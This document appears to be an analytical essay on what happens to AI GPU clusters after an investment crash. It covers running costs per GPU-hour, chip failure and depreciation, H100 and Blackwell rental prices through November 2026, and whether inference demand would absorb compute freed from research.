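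These figures leave out interest and the building. Philpot, in *Neocloud Unit Economics*, estimates about $50,000 per chip including a new building, or $1.14 per GPU-hour over five years. His employer sells hardware to Bitcoin miners and argues that the miners' existing sites give them an advantage.

Electricity is a small part of the running cost. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, found that an H100 server never drew more than about 8.4 kilowatts during training, although the manufacturer rates it at 10.2. The highest average draw per server in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) was 7.79 kilowatts, or 9.7 megawatts for 1,250 servers. Cooling and power losses add about 25% in the newest rented data centers, according to Patel and Nishball's *GPU Cloud Economics Explained* (2023). With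 those included, the cluster's electricity costs $8.9 million a year at Epoch AI's average American price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Space costs more than electricity. In 2023 Patel and Nishball estimated that hosting one GPU server cost $1,871 a month, apparently including power. Subtracting the electricity leaves about 22 cents per GPU-hour.

David Bader, a computer scientist quoted in Duffy's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout*, estimates that about 9% of GPUs fail each year. Replacing them with used chips at $5,000 each, the price in the earlier example, adds 5 cents for repairs. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a price of $18,500 for a used H100 in March 2026. Repairs would cost 19 cents at that price, but a crash would presumably make spare chips cheaper too. The last cost is staff, assumed here to be 20 people at $275,000 each, the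 figure for GPU engineers in Introl's *GPU Infrastructure TCO Model*.

| Cost | Per GPU-hour | Per year for the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, including cooling | $0.10 | $8.9 million |
| Space | $0.22 | $19.2 million |
| Repairs | $0.05 | $4.5 million |
| Staff | $0.06 | $5.5 million |
| Total | $0.43 | $38.1 million |

The cost of space is the least certain. CloudRift's *The True Cost of GPU Ownership* gives a market price of $170 to $200 per kilowatt a month. If customers pay for electricity on top of that, the total rises to a little over 50 cents.

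Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost about $2.65 an hour in May 2026, according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*. That rent could fall by 84% before the owner would save money by switching off the whole cluster. An owner who also owns the building, or can't get out of the lease, saves nothing on space by switching off, so would keep going until the rent fell to about 21 cents. An owner who finds customers for only 70% of the hours still pays for space, repairs and staff all year, so needs a rent of a little under 60 cents.

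### How quickly the chips wear out

Large training runs are interrupted often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its Llama 3 models, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 H100s. GPU problems caused 58.7% of them, or about ten interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs.

That is close to Bader's 9%, but many interruptions leave the chip usable. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the program fixed 73% of failures. In training jobs at ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware fixed only 22.7%.

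The example cluster would have nearly three interruptions a day. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, found that the best operators have about one failure a week per 512 H100s. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports a similar rate of 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. Three a day is a nuisance but no reason to scrap a cluster, since the 32,000-GPU run behind the second figure still spent at least 95% of its time on useful training.

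Estimates of permanent wear differ much more. *GATE* (2025), a growth model of AI automation, assumes that 30% of compute wears out each year. It bases this on Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, whose GPUs lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing. At that rate, nearly 90% would have failed within seven years. But *SSH-Net* (2026) counts failures in only 4,220 of 19,319 Titan GPUs, or 22%, over nearly seven years. Some of those GPUs ran for only part of that time, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The 2.8-year average may cover only the GPUs that failed, which would greatly understate the typical lifetime.

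Cao and colleagues tested how old chips hold up without the manufacturer's support. They built a cluster from 128 used V100s, a chip two generations older than the H100, and ran it for a year. Resets fixed 50 of the 58 incidents. Only one of the eight hardware failures was in a GPU. The sample is small, and the team had tested the chips beforehand and discarded the weak ones.

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites worse figures for IBM, whose AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. A lender who seizes a cluster may have no warranty and no technicians who know it. Leaving failed chips unrepaired would quickly become expensive, because chips share servers. If 9% of chips fail at random in a year, 53% of the eight-chip servers will have at least one dead chip. Technicians can move the working chips into complete servers, but their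 labor adds to the cost of running the cluster.

### Why companies retire chips that still work

A chip can also become obsolete while it still works. According to *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026), the peak speed of Nvidia's AI chips rose by 64% a year between 2020 and 2025. An H100 has about a quarter of the peak speed of the B300, the newest chip in that comparison.

Whether V100s are cheaper to use than newer H100s depends on the size of the model. Assuming American electricity prices and three years of use, Cao and colleagues found that V100s could run a model with 8 billion parameters for much less per token (a fragment of text) than H100s could. With 70 billion parameters, V100s cost nearly three times as much per token as H100s, even at the March 2026 price of $60 per V100. A V100 has 16 gigabytes of memory, so a large model has to be split across many of them, and together they use a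 lot of electricity.

During a boom, old chips also occupy scarce power connections. Philpot puts electricity at only 3 to 4% of a neocloud's revenue, but a new site may wait years for a grid connection, so the owner of a full site has to remove old chips to make room for new ones. Replacing chips after one generation brings a modest gain. A GPU in Nvidia's GB200 system draws 1,200 watts, compared with 700 for an H100, and is about 2.3 times as fast, so it does about a third more work with the same power. After four years of the 40% annual efficiency gains that Alderson assumes, new chips would do nearly four times as much work as H100s with the same power, and an owner who kept 10,000 H100s would give up the work of almost 30,000 more.

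A crash would relieve this pressure. If few new chips were arriving and some data centers stood partly empty, an old chip would be worth running as long as its revenue covered its running cost. Companies would probably keep chips longer than they did in the boom.

Even in the boom, some old chips stayed in use. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in late 2025 that GPUs shipped six years earlier were "still running at full utilization". She has an interest in saying so, but used prices partly support the claim. Cao and colleagues found A100s, released in 2020 for $12,000, selling for $1,900 in March 2026. Buyers would hardly pay that unless they expected the chips to earn more than they cost to run. But V100s, which are two years older, had fallen from $10,000 to $60.

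Cao and colleagues fitted a curve to each chip's prices and found that the decline speeds up with age. The curves imply that a five-year-old A100 kept about 42% of its launch price, and a five-year-old V100 only 18%. A bust could push H100 prices down much faster. But according to Philpot, used H100 servers were becoming more expensive in 2026 because both new and old chips were in short supply.

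### The dispute over depreciation

Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, reporting part of it as depreciation each year. If a company buys $60 billion of servers, it reports depreciation of $10 billion a year over six years, or $20 billion a year over three. Choosing six years instead of three raises its reported profit by $10 billion in each of the first three years, although it has spent the same amount of cash.

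Large technology companies steadily lengthened the periods over which they depreciate their servers between 2020 and 2024, according to the National Law Review. In 2025 Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers, while Meta lengthened its own again. Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, then accused the big AI spenders of exaggerating their profits. He argued that AI chips have an economic life of two or three years, and that the companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The Economist estimated that using a three-year life would reduce the annual pre-tax profits of the five largest spenders by $26 billion, or about 8%, and that a two-year life would double the reduction, as reported in Fortune (2025).

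Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because that is how long they use them. The rise in prices of used chips in 2026 also counts against Burry's argument, though a shortage can make almost any working chip valuable. Neither side has yet seen how modern AI chips fare in a glut.

How long the chips last matters a great deal to investors. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs about $7 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts seven years, and $13 billion if it lasts three. If Burry is right that a chip must repay its price within three years, the boom is less profitable than it looks and a crash is more likely. But the chips' lifespan matters less for how much compute a crash would leave behind, because after those three years a new owner could still run them profitably for another three at 43 cents an hour.

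Bader told CNN that GPUs can train AI models for 18 to 24 months and then handle inference for around five more years. These figures apply to companies that can buy better GPUs after two years. After a crash, a laboratory that could not replace its GPUs would have good reason to keep training on them.

### What researchers could do with the cluster

The example cluster could train one of the largest models of 2024. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. An H100 can do at most 990 trillion operations a second, and Meta achieved 41% of that on its own cluster. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would repeat the run in about 15 weeks, for roughly $11 million in running costs.

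The example cluster is far too small for a current frontier training run. *GATE*'s default for the largest run at the start of 2025 is 5 × 10^25 operations. If training compute then kept growing four- to fivefold a year, the largest run at the end of 2026 would need about 10^27 operations, which would take the example cluster nearly eight years. The 10^27 figure is an extrapolation because laboratories rarely publish their training compute, but the clusters they build also suggest a large gap. *MCCL* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Meta are competing to deploy single training clusters of more than 100,000 chips.

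Combining small clusters for training would be difficult. In ordinary training, each group of chips processes different data, and the resulting updates to the model must be combined before the next step. For a model with 405 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, this can mean sending about 810 gigabytes. Over a link of 100 gigabits per second between two sites, that takes more than a minute per step, during which the chips sit idle. Each server in a typical H100 cluster has 32 times that bandwidth. Developers can have the sites exchange updates less often, but this changes how the model learns, and developers would need to show that it works at frontier scale.

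Small experiments don't have this problem. One that uses a thousandth of Llama 3's training compute would occupy 250 H100s for about four days and cost $11,000 to run. The whole cluster could complete about 3,500 of these a year. They would also fit on smaller neoclouds' clusters. Most new neocloud clusters in 2024 had 2,048 GPUs or fewer, according to Patel and Nishball. AI research agents are similarly easy to spread across sites. A crash could therefore leave plenty of compute for testing ideas at small scale but much less for testing whether the best ones still work in a frontier model.

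### Who would end up with the chips

A lender who seizes the chips may not get a place to run them. Neoclouds often lease their space, as CoreWeave does from Core Scientific, and a large customer guarantees the rent, according to Measured AI.

If that customer still wants the compute, the lender's best choice is usually to find another company to operate the cluster. The customer would then keep using the same chips, so the default would not free any for other researchers.

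If the customer has gone too, the lender and the landlord have to bargain. In the example, the landlord earns about $19 million a year from the space. A landlord with no other tenant in sight would do better to accept half of that than to leave the hall empty. One with a new tenant waiting could insist on the full rent or tell the lender to remove the chips. Moving them would take time. Even for a new cluster, Patel and Nishball recommend three to four weeks of testing at the factory, followed by about two weeks of installation. A used cluster would also need another site with 12 spare megawatts. Before any of this, a bankruptcy court might stop creditors from taking the chips while the company reorganized, as courts did with railroads.

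Export rules limit who can buy used chips. The Trump administration decided to allow sales of the H200, a close relative of the H100, to China in return for a 25% cut of the sales, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. If a lender could get permission to sell used chips there, Chinese demand might keep the price from falling as far. Otherwise, more of the chips would stay in the United States and allied countries and be cheap there.

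Hyperscalers could probably run the chips most cheaply, because they have efficient data centers, staff and, after a crash, perhaps empty space. They could use the chips for research, but also to serve customers or replace older machines. Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology policy researcher at Princeton, argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* that cheap three-year-old chips would not let newcomers challenge the giants, who can afford the latest hardware. His argument would be weaker if the giants had also stopped buying it, but they would still own far more chips than anyone else.

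Surviving AI laboratories have the strongest reason to use the chips for research, but they may not have the money to buy them and would probably rent instead.

Universities would almost certainly use these clusters for research, but they would struggle to pay the running costs. A university given the example cluster would still need $38 million a year to run it. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs of several types. A university could more realistically take on a cluster of about that size, which would cost around $4.4 million a year by the same calculation. AI researchers there would also share it with other fields. A government could afford the whole cluster and reserve it for AI research, but it would have to decide to do so during a downturn, when other demands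 on its budget were growing.

A lender who keeps the chips will rent them to whoever pays most, so researchers would have to outbid companies that use AI to serve customers.

### How fast the research value would fade

Suppose that 9% of the chips fail each year and nobody replaces them, but technicians keep the remaining servers complete. The second column of the table shows how much of the cluster's original compute would be left if no new chips arrived anywhere. The third compares the remaining compute with that of a new cluster that starts with the same number of chips, assuming chip makers keep raising peak speed by 64% a year.

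| Years after the crash | Share of original compute | Compute relative to a new cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 55% |
| 3 | 75% | 17% |
| 5 | 62% | 5% |

The cluster would age much more slowly in a complete freeze, because researchers elsewhere would have nothing better. For a buyer with a fixed budget, the difference is smaller than the third column shows, because newer chips cost more. A GB200 system costs 1.6 to 1.7 times as much per GPU as an H100 system.

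Better software could make up for some of the lost chips. Patel and Nishball found that improvements to Nvidia's software raised the training speed of one model on the same H100s by 57% during 2024. A gain of that size would offset nearly five years of failures at 9% a year. But most such gains come while a chip is new, and speeds on another model improved only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025.

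Under the AI Futures Model's formula, losing 38% of research compute over five years would make progress about 1.4 times slower than if every chip had survived. At *GATE*'s rate of wear, only 17% of the compute would be left and progress would be four times slower. The Titan failure counts and the year-long test of used V100s suggest that the smaller loss is more likely if the cluster is maintained. Without repairs, half of the hardware would fail in one to three years at IBM's failure rates, so the outcome would depend heavily on whether the new owners kept paying for technicians and spare parts.

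## What GPU rental prices from 2023 to 2026 reveal

Rents for AI chips would probably fall in a crash, but they can also fall during a boom, as they did in 2024 and 2025 while companies were spending more on AI every year. Rents rose steeply in 2026, though some slipped again in November.

The H100 is the best chip to follow because companies have rented it throughout this period. The H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. The A100 is older, and the B200 and B300 belong to the newer Blackwell generation.

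### Why published prices disagree

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two hourly rental prices for the H100 in the same week of October. An index of completed neocloud rentals stood at $2.74, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53. The index gives more weight to large rentals, whose customers can often negotiate a discount. The median counts every advertisement equally, even if nobody rented at that price.

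Rental terms can affect the price more than the chip does. Providers charge much less for capacity they can take back at short notice, which CoreWeave and Microsoft call "spot" capacity. Late in November, according to Waters, CoreWeave advertised H100s at $6.16 an hour on demand and $2.46 spot, while Microsoft's prices were $12.29 and $2.27. Elsewhere, including in reports about SpaceX, "spot price" means the price of a short-term rental.

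Long contracts are only sometimes cheaper than short ones. In April 2026, the rental-price tracker Silicon Data (2026) found that they cost about as much as renting on demand, and occasionally more, because buyers wanted to be sure of getting chips. By October, long contracts seemed much cheaper. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) put IREN's five-year contract with Microsoft at $9.7 million per megawatt a year, compared with about $40 million for CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months.

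The IREN contract comes to about $2.91 per GPU-hour across its 76,000 chips. CoreWeave's short contracts would cost about $12 per GPU-hour, assuming the same number of chips per megawatt. Part of that gap arose because Microsoft signed the IREN contract in November 2025, before rents rose. Another five-year contract, between IREN and Nvidia, is priced at a little under half of CoreWeave's short-term rate.

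A reliable price series therefore has to come from a single index. The table mainly uses figures from Silicon Data and from Ornn, a start-up whose index is based on completed trades.

| Date | Index or source | H100 rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Silicon Data | just under $2.00 |
| January 2026 | Ornn | about $2.47 |
| Low point, January–March 2026 | Ornn | about $1.90 |
| May 2026 | Measured AI, one-year contract | $2.65 |
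| August 2026 | Silicon Data | nearly $3.00 |
| 16 October 2026 | Completed neocloud rentals (EconoTimes) | $2.74 |
| Late October 2026 | Ornn | about $3.33 |
| Late November 2026 | Ornn | $3.19 |

Silicon Data's prices come from *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news report. The three approximate Ornn prices are calculations. Waters gives the November price and says it had fallen 4.2% in a month. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used Ornn's data in October and found that H100 rents had risen 35% since January. Another Russian report, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), says H100 rents fell to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter.

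The second Russian report puts the H100's rise by October at 54%, not 35%. But its figures for different chips run from 9% to 143%, the same range Andreessen Horowitz gave for how far rents exceeded a standard depreciation schedule. The report probably mixes up the two comparisons.

### The fall before 2026

AI developers struggled to get enough H100s in 2023, but public price records from that year are poor. SemiAnalysis's *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the firm has tracked rents for its clients since 2023. Ornn began tracking them only in 2025. Silicon Data's chief executive, quoted by CME Group (2026), said that for years two buyers of the same capacity "could pay wildly different prices". So it is hard to say how far the H100's rent fell from its peak, although we know roughly where it ended up.

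The 2025 decline varied by provider. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a Financial Times report that the rent for one Nvidia chip fell from about $3.20 an hour early that year to $2.80. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle hardly changed their rates, so smaller competitors such as neoclouds pulled the average down. An index that covers only neoclouds would therefore show a steeper fall than one that includes the large clouds.

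Rental prices probably fell partly because many neoclouds were opening clusters. Better chips also lower the rent that owners can charge for older ones. A GPU in Nvidia's GB200 system is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. If it rents for $4.60 an hour, an H100 has to rent for $2.00 or less to offer at least as much speed per dollar.

A start-up that reserved too much capacity can push rents down further. Suppose, with invented prices, that it has promised to pay $4.00 an hour for a year and then runs out of uses for the chips. It owes the money either way, so subletting them for even 30 cents an hour reduces its loss. An owner would switch the chips off at that price, because running them costs about 43 cents an hour. Price indexes can't show how much of the decline came from such resales and how much from new clusters or better chips.

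Even at the low point, Ornn's H100 price of about $1.90 an hour was more than four times the running cost. It was also above the cost of buying and running an H100 in a new building, which is about $1.35 an hour over five years of constant use, before interest. A neocloud that rented out its chips for only 70% of the hours would have roughly broken even before interest. Rents were low enough to hurt weak companies but still high enough to give some companies a reason to buy more chips.

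Lower rents made research cheaper. An experiment with a thousandth of Llama 3's training compute takes about 25,000 H100-hours, which would have cost roughly $50,000 at Silicon Data's January 2026 price and $75,000 by August. But the price indexes don't show who rented the chips or what they used them for. A rise in the number of AI papers wouldn't prove that lower rents led to more research either, because the field's staff and budgets were also growing. To connect low rents to particular results, researchers would have to report where they rented their compute and what they paid.

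### Why rents rose in 2026

Prices for newer chips recovered first. On Ornn's index, the B200 cost $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 and $4.95 six weeks later, according to Tunguz. The price gap he gives between the B200 and H200 implies that the H200 rose from $2.03 to $3.15. The H100 followed in May, with its price on the index up 63% in a month, according to Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*. By October, the H200's price had risen 160% since January and the B200's 120%. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year.

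The indexes differ even more on the B200 than on the H100. Silicon Data's B200 price rose from just under $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August, a much smaller rise than Ornn's. Comparing Silicon Data's January price with Ornn's March price would make it look as if B200 rents had halved in two months.

Tunguz links the increases to new AI models because every major release since September 2025 came before or during a jump in B200 rents. This evidence is weak, since laboratories release models so often that almost any jump would fall near a release. The shortages he describes in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* are more direct evidence of strong demand. A lack of compute was causing outages at Anthropic and had forced OpenAI to cancel products.

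Some older chips went to Anthropic. In May it leased SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which has more than 220,000 GPUs, mainly to serve its own customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*.

Supply problems could also have raised rents. Semafor mentions shortages of memory chips, and data centers were waiting for power. If these problems caused the rise, it is weak evidence that customers would pay for a much larger stock of chips once they ended.

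The most striking sign of strong demand came from Nvidia. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, Observer reports. Nvidia benefits when its chips seem to hold their value, and a doubling was the largest increase, not the average.

The doubling probably applied mostly to H200s, or to customers whose first contracts were unusually cheap. If Ornn's late-November price of $3.19 was double an H100 customer's original rate, that customer had been paying only about $1.60, less than the index's low point in early 2026. 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) explains that customers with fixed-price contracts had been paying less than the current market rate, so providers could charge them more when the contracts ended. Such increases partly reflect market rises from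 months earlier.

H100 rents rose about 50% between January and August 2026, by Silicon Data's prices, so the earlier fall was not the start of a lasting glut. There may still have been a small surplus that growing demand used up. If a quarter of all chips are idle and demand doubles every year, the idle chips will all be in use again after five months, provided no new ones arrive. A surplus could last much longer after a crash that also stopped demand from growing.

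### The signs of weakness in November

On 25 November SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceX had cut its quoted price for renting Blackwell chips in small clusters from about $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). SpaceX was also offering new customers about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic might stop renting in 2027, for about $5 an hour.

SpaceX's quotes are one seller's asking prices, and they were still high. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives market prices of $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300 on 28 November, from an index it doesn't name. SpaceX's old quotes were far above those prices, and its new ones were close. Its H200 offer was about a quarter below the $6.88 market price in the same article, but more than double the H200 rent that Tunguz's March figures imply.

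The investment research firm New Street Research thinks SpaceX's Blackwell price cut gave small customers roughly the price that Anthropic and Google already paid, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026). IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) reports a different explanation from Elon Musk, who said that rents were rising for large, complete clusters built for training and falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs.

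Musk has an obvious interest in denying that demand is weak. But if he is right, cheaper compute was becoming available for small experiments and not for frontier training runs. An average rental price would not show this difference.

The Information, a technology news outlet, reported larger declines in long contracts, according to the Taiwanese news site NOWnews. An unnamed executive at a company that runs AI models for customers said multiyear rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40% in recent weeks. Eugene Cheah, who heads Featherless AI, had just agreed to leases of three to five years on two Blackwell chips at up to 20% below October's average. Each figure comes from a single company that buys compute and so gains if sellers believe prices are falling.

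On Ornn's index, the hourly rent for a B200 fell by only 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. Long-term rents may have fallen faster than short-term ones because owners expected a weaker market later. Tight credit is another possible reason, since a neocloud that needs a signed long-term contract to get a loan might accept a low rent even while its existing chips are fully booked.

NOWnews also reports that sellers made up 59% of participants at an event for trading GPU contracts, and buyers 23%. Some of the sellers were AI companies that, like the start-up, were trying to pass on capacity they had already agreed to rent. But the number of participants on each side does not measure demand, since one large laboratory could want more chips than all the sellers were offering. Companies with spare capacity also have more reason to attend than companies whose chips are all in use.

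According to Waters, American export rules had made it harder to ship advanced chips to several Asian countries, and some of the surplus capacity had piled up in the region. At the start of November, GMI Cloud, an Asian provider, was renting out B200s for $5.00, when the median advertised price was $8.19.

Rents had partly recovered by the end of the month. SemiAnalysis saw a slight rebound, and in the week to 28 November EconoTimes recorded rises of 2.1% for the H100, 4.7% for the B200 and 14.7% for the H200, although the B300 fell 5.7%. Similar falls earlier in the year had not lasted. For example, the H200's rent fell by about a quarter after a spike in late May, then rose again. The reported drop in multiyear rents would be more serious if other companies' contracts confirmed it.

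On 1 December S&P Global Energy announced daily prices for the H100, H200, B200 and B300, with separate figures for capacity the provider can take back. These should make later comparisons easier, but the series is still too new to show whether November's decline continued.

### What a falling rent can mean

In a glut, rents fall because builders add chips faster than demand grows. Researchers can then rent more compute, and AI companies may still be growing. If rents fall because customers want less compute, researchers also get cheap chips for a while, but the income that pays for new chips shrinks. Better chips can also lower the rent of older ones without a glut or a drop in demand. We can't tell these causes apart from rents alone, so the table also includes the number of GPU-hours that customers pay for.

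| Cause of the fall | Rents | GPU-hours sold |
|---|---|---|
| More chips than customers need | Old and new chips both fall | Still rising, but more chips stand idle |
| Better new chips | Old chips fall most | Rising or steady |
| Weaker demand | Old and new chips both fall | Falling |

Better chips don't explain November's rental prices very well. Nvidia had just begun shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, and sold nearly $20 billion of it in one quarter. If Rubin were the main cause of the fall in Blackwell rents, Hopper rents should have fallen at least as much. Instead, in the last full week of November, rents rose for Hopper's H100 and H200 and fell for Blackwell's B300. The H100 was still cheap for its speed, since a B300 is more than twice as fast but cost about 3.7 times as much to rent. Better chips may therefore keep the H100's rent low, but they don't explain why Blackwell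 rents fell.

A glut is harder to tell from weak demand, because both lower the rent of every chip. Neoclouds could settle the question by publishing how many GPU-hours they had available and how many they sold. Breaking these figures down by cluster size and region would also show whether a frontier laboratory could use the unsold chips.

Prices for future rentals can show what buyers and sellers expect. Suppose a one-year contract costs $3.00 an hour and a two-year contract costs $2.50. Ignoring interest, the second year costs $2.00 an hour, so they expect rents to fall. Silicon Data began publishing estimates of future rental prices, up to three years ahead, in April 2026. CME Group, which runs financial exchanges, planned to start trading H100 and B200 futures in October. If only the H100's future price fell, the reason would probably be better chips, but a fall in both prices would mean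 traders expected a glut or weaker demand.

Rents could also collapse without an investment crash. RenewEconomy's *Spitting chips* estimates that supply will catch up with demand around 2028 and that rents for older chips will then fall towards the cost of running them. An H100 would become very cheap to rent, but companies might still be buying newer chips and training larger models. Low rents for older chips would be evidence of a crash only if orders for new chips had fallen too.

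## Whether inference would absorb the compute that training gives up

Cheap chips speed up AI progress only if researchers get to use them. If laboratories cut back on training after a crash, the chips could go to serving customers instead. Whether that happens depends a lot on why the money ran out, because a laboratory that loses its lenders may still have plenty of customers.

### How laboratories divide their compute

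OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Inference accounted for $1.8 billion of that and R&D for about $5 billion. These figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs make up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest pays for experiments, model-generated training data and models that are never released. A laboratory that gives up R&D compute would therefore mostly give up experiments, which algorithmic progress depends on in the growth models.

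By 2025 OpenAI was splitting its compute about evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The best figures for 2026 come from Anthropic's IPO filing, which Tom's Hardware analyzes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The table combines these with Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025, which are based on press reports.

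| Laboratory and period | Compute spending | Serving customers | R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 26% | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | 40% | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | At most 27% | At least 66% |

The last row is partly an estimate by Tom's Hardware, and up to 7% of the spending in it went to free access to Claude. The R&D share also includes Anthropic's own use of Claude, which is technically inference but may help research.

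### Why paying customers might come first

Suppose, with invented prices, that a laboratory earns $6 from each GPU-hour spent serving customers, while its researchers value an hour of experiments at $4. The laboratory moves chips to serving until another hour there would earn less than $4. A university that can afford only $2 an hour gets nothing, because every hour is worth at least $4 to the laboratory. If demand for inference is large enough, no cheap surplus reaches outside researchers.

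Anthropic's accounts seem to support this only in part. In the first half of 2026, it received $16.3 billion from customers and spent $2.4 billion on serving them, or almost $7 of revenue per dollar of serving cost. It also had more demand than it could meet. Yet it gave research and internal use more than twice as much compute as it gave paying customers. Spending on research and internal use had grown about fivefold in a year, while spending on serving had grown 2.3-fold.

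So a laboratory doesn't simply give its chips to whatever earns the most today. Research can bring in more revenue later, and the $7 is an average, so an extra hour of serving might have earned much less. But a laboratory that is running out of cash can't wait as long for that later revenue. After a crash, it might well choose serving over research, which Anthropic didn't do in the boom.

An owner without a leading model would earn far less from inference. Many companies can serve the same open model, so competition keeps the price close to cost. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) found that providers of two Llama 3 models seemed to charge less than twice what the GPUs cost to rent. A lender who seized a cluster would therefore probably earn more by renting it to a laboratory with a popular model than by serving an open model itself.

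In the closest real example, Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1, inference absorbed compute that another developer had given up. SpaceX's AI business had used the data center for its own models. Anthropic prepared to run Claude there within days, according to Techopedia.

But Anthropic manages its compute as one shared pool, and IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) reports that the lease covers both training and inference. If Anthropic moved Claude's customers to Colossus 1, that may have freed chips elsewhere for research. Tracking one cluster therefore can't show the overall change in compute available for research.

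Chips freed from training could also go to uses other than inference at the laboratories. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five largest frontier developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Other companies use AI chips to run open models, generate video and choose which posts and advertisements to show. Recommendations used about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025, by outside estimates. Meta could move chips from its frontier laboratory to advertising without needing more chatbot customers.

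OpenAI and Anthropic together had compute equal to about 2.9 million H100s at the end of 2025. If R&D used half of OpenAI's and 60% of Anthropic's, that was about 1.6 million, or a tenth of the 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were in operation worldwide. All other uses would have had to grow by only 11% to absorb it. That would be easy in a boom, but in a crash many of the other users might be cutting back too.

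### How much would usage have to grow?

To keep the chips in use, sellers would probably have to lower their prices. AI companies usually charge by the token. How much usage would rise depends on the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 1, a 1% price cut raises usage by about 1%. If the elasticity e stays constant over larger price changes, halving the price multiplies usage by 2^e, which is about 1.4 if e is 0.5, 2 if e is 1 and 4 if e is 2.

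More tokens don't always require more chips. If engineers double the number of tokens a chip produces in an hour, usage has to double just to keep the same chips busy. The compute needed is

GPU-hours = tokens used ÷ tokens per GPU-hour.

The table shows what has to happen when the token price falls by half. The last column is for a laboratory that also wants to double its inference compute. A laboratory that splits its compute evenly between research and inference would have to do this if it gave up all its research.

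| Tokens per GPU-hour | Usage needed to keep inference compute level | Elasticity needed | Usage needed to double inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | No growth | 0 | 2 times |
| 1.5 times as many | 1.5 times | 0.6 | 3 times |
| Twice as many | 2 times | 1 | 4 times |
| 3 times as many | 3 times | 1.6 | 6 times |

If demand is inelastic (e below 1), using more chips for inference also reduces sellers' revenue. Suppose laboratories move enough chips from research to raise inference compute by 50%, with no change in efficiency. If e is 2, an 18% price cut creates enough demand to use the added chips, and revenue rises by 22%. If e is 0.5, the price has to fall by 56%, and revenue drops by a third. Laboratories as a group would then do better to leave the chips in research or stop renting them. One laboratory could still gain by taking customers from its rivals, but the rivals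 could cut their prices too.

An unsold hour of chip time has no later value. Customers can't store or resell tokens, as *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) points out, so nobody can buy up a surplus and hold it until the market recovers. If demand is inelastic, a surplus would push token prices down quickly, and chip rents would probably fall too. Researchers who rent chips would then benefit most.

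### What token prices and usage show so far

Colette Kress of Nvidia said on 17 November that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May while usage rose, according to Observer. If the whole fall came from efficiency gains, usage would have had to grow about 2.5-fold in about six months for inference to need as many chips as before.

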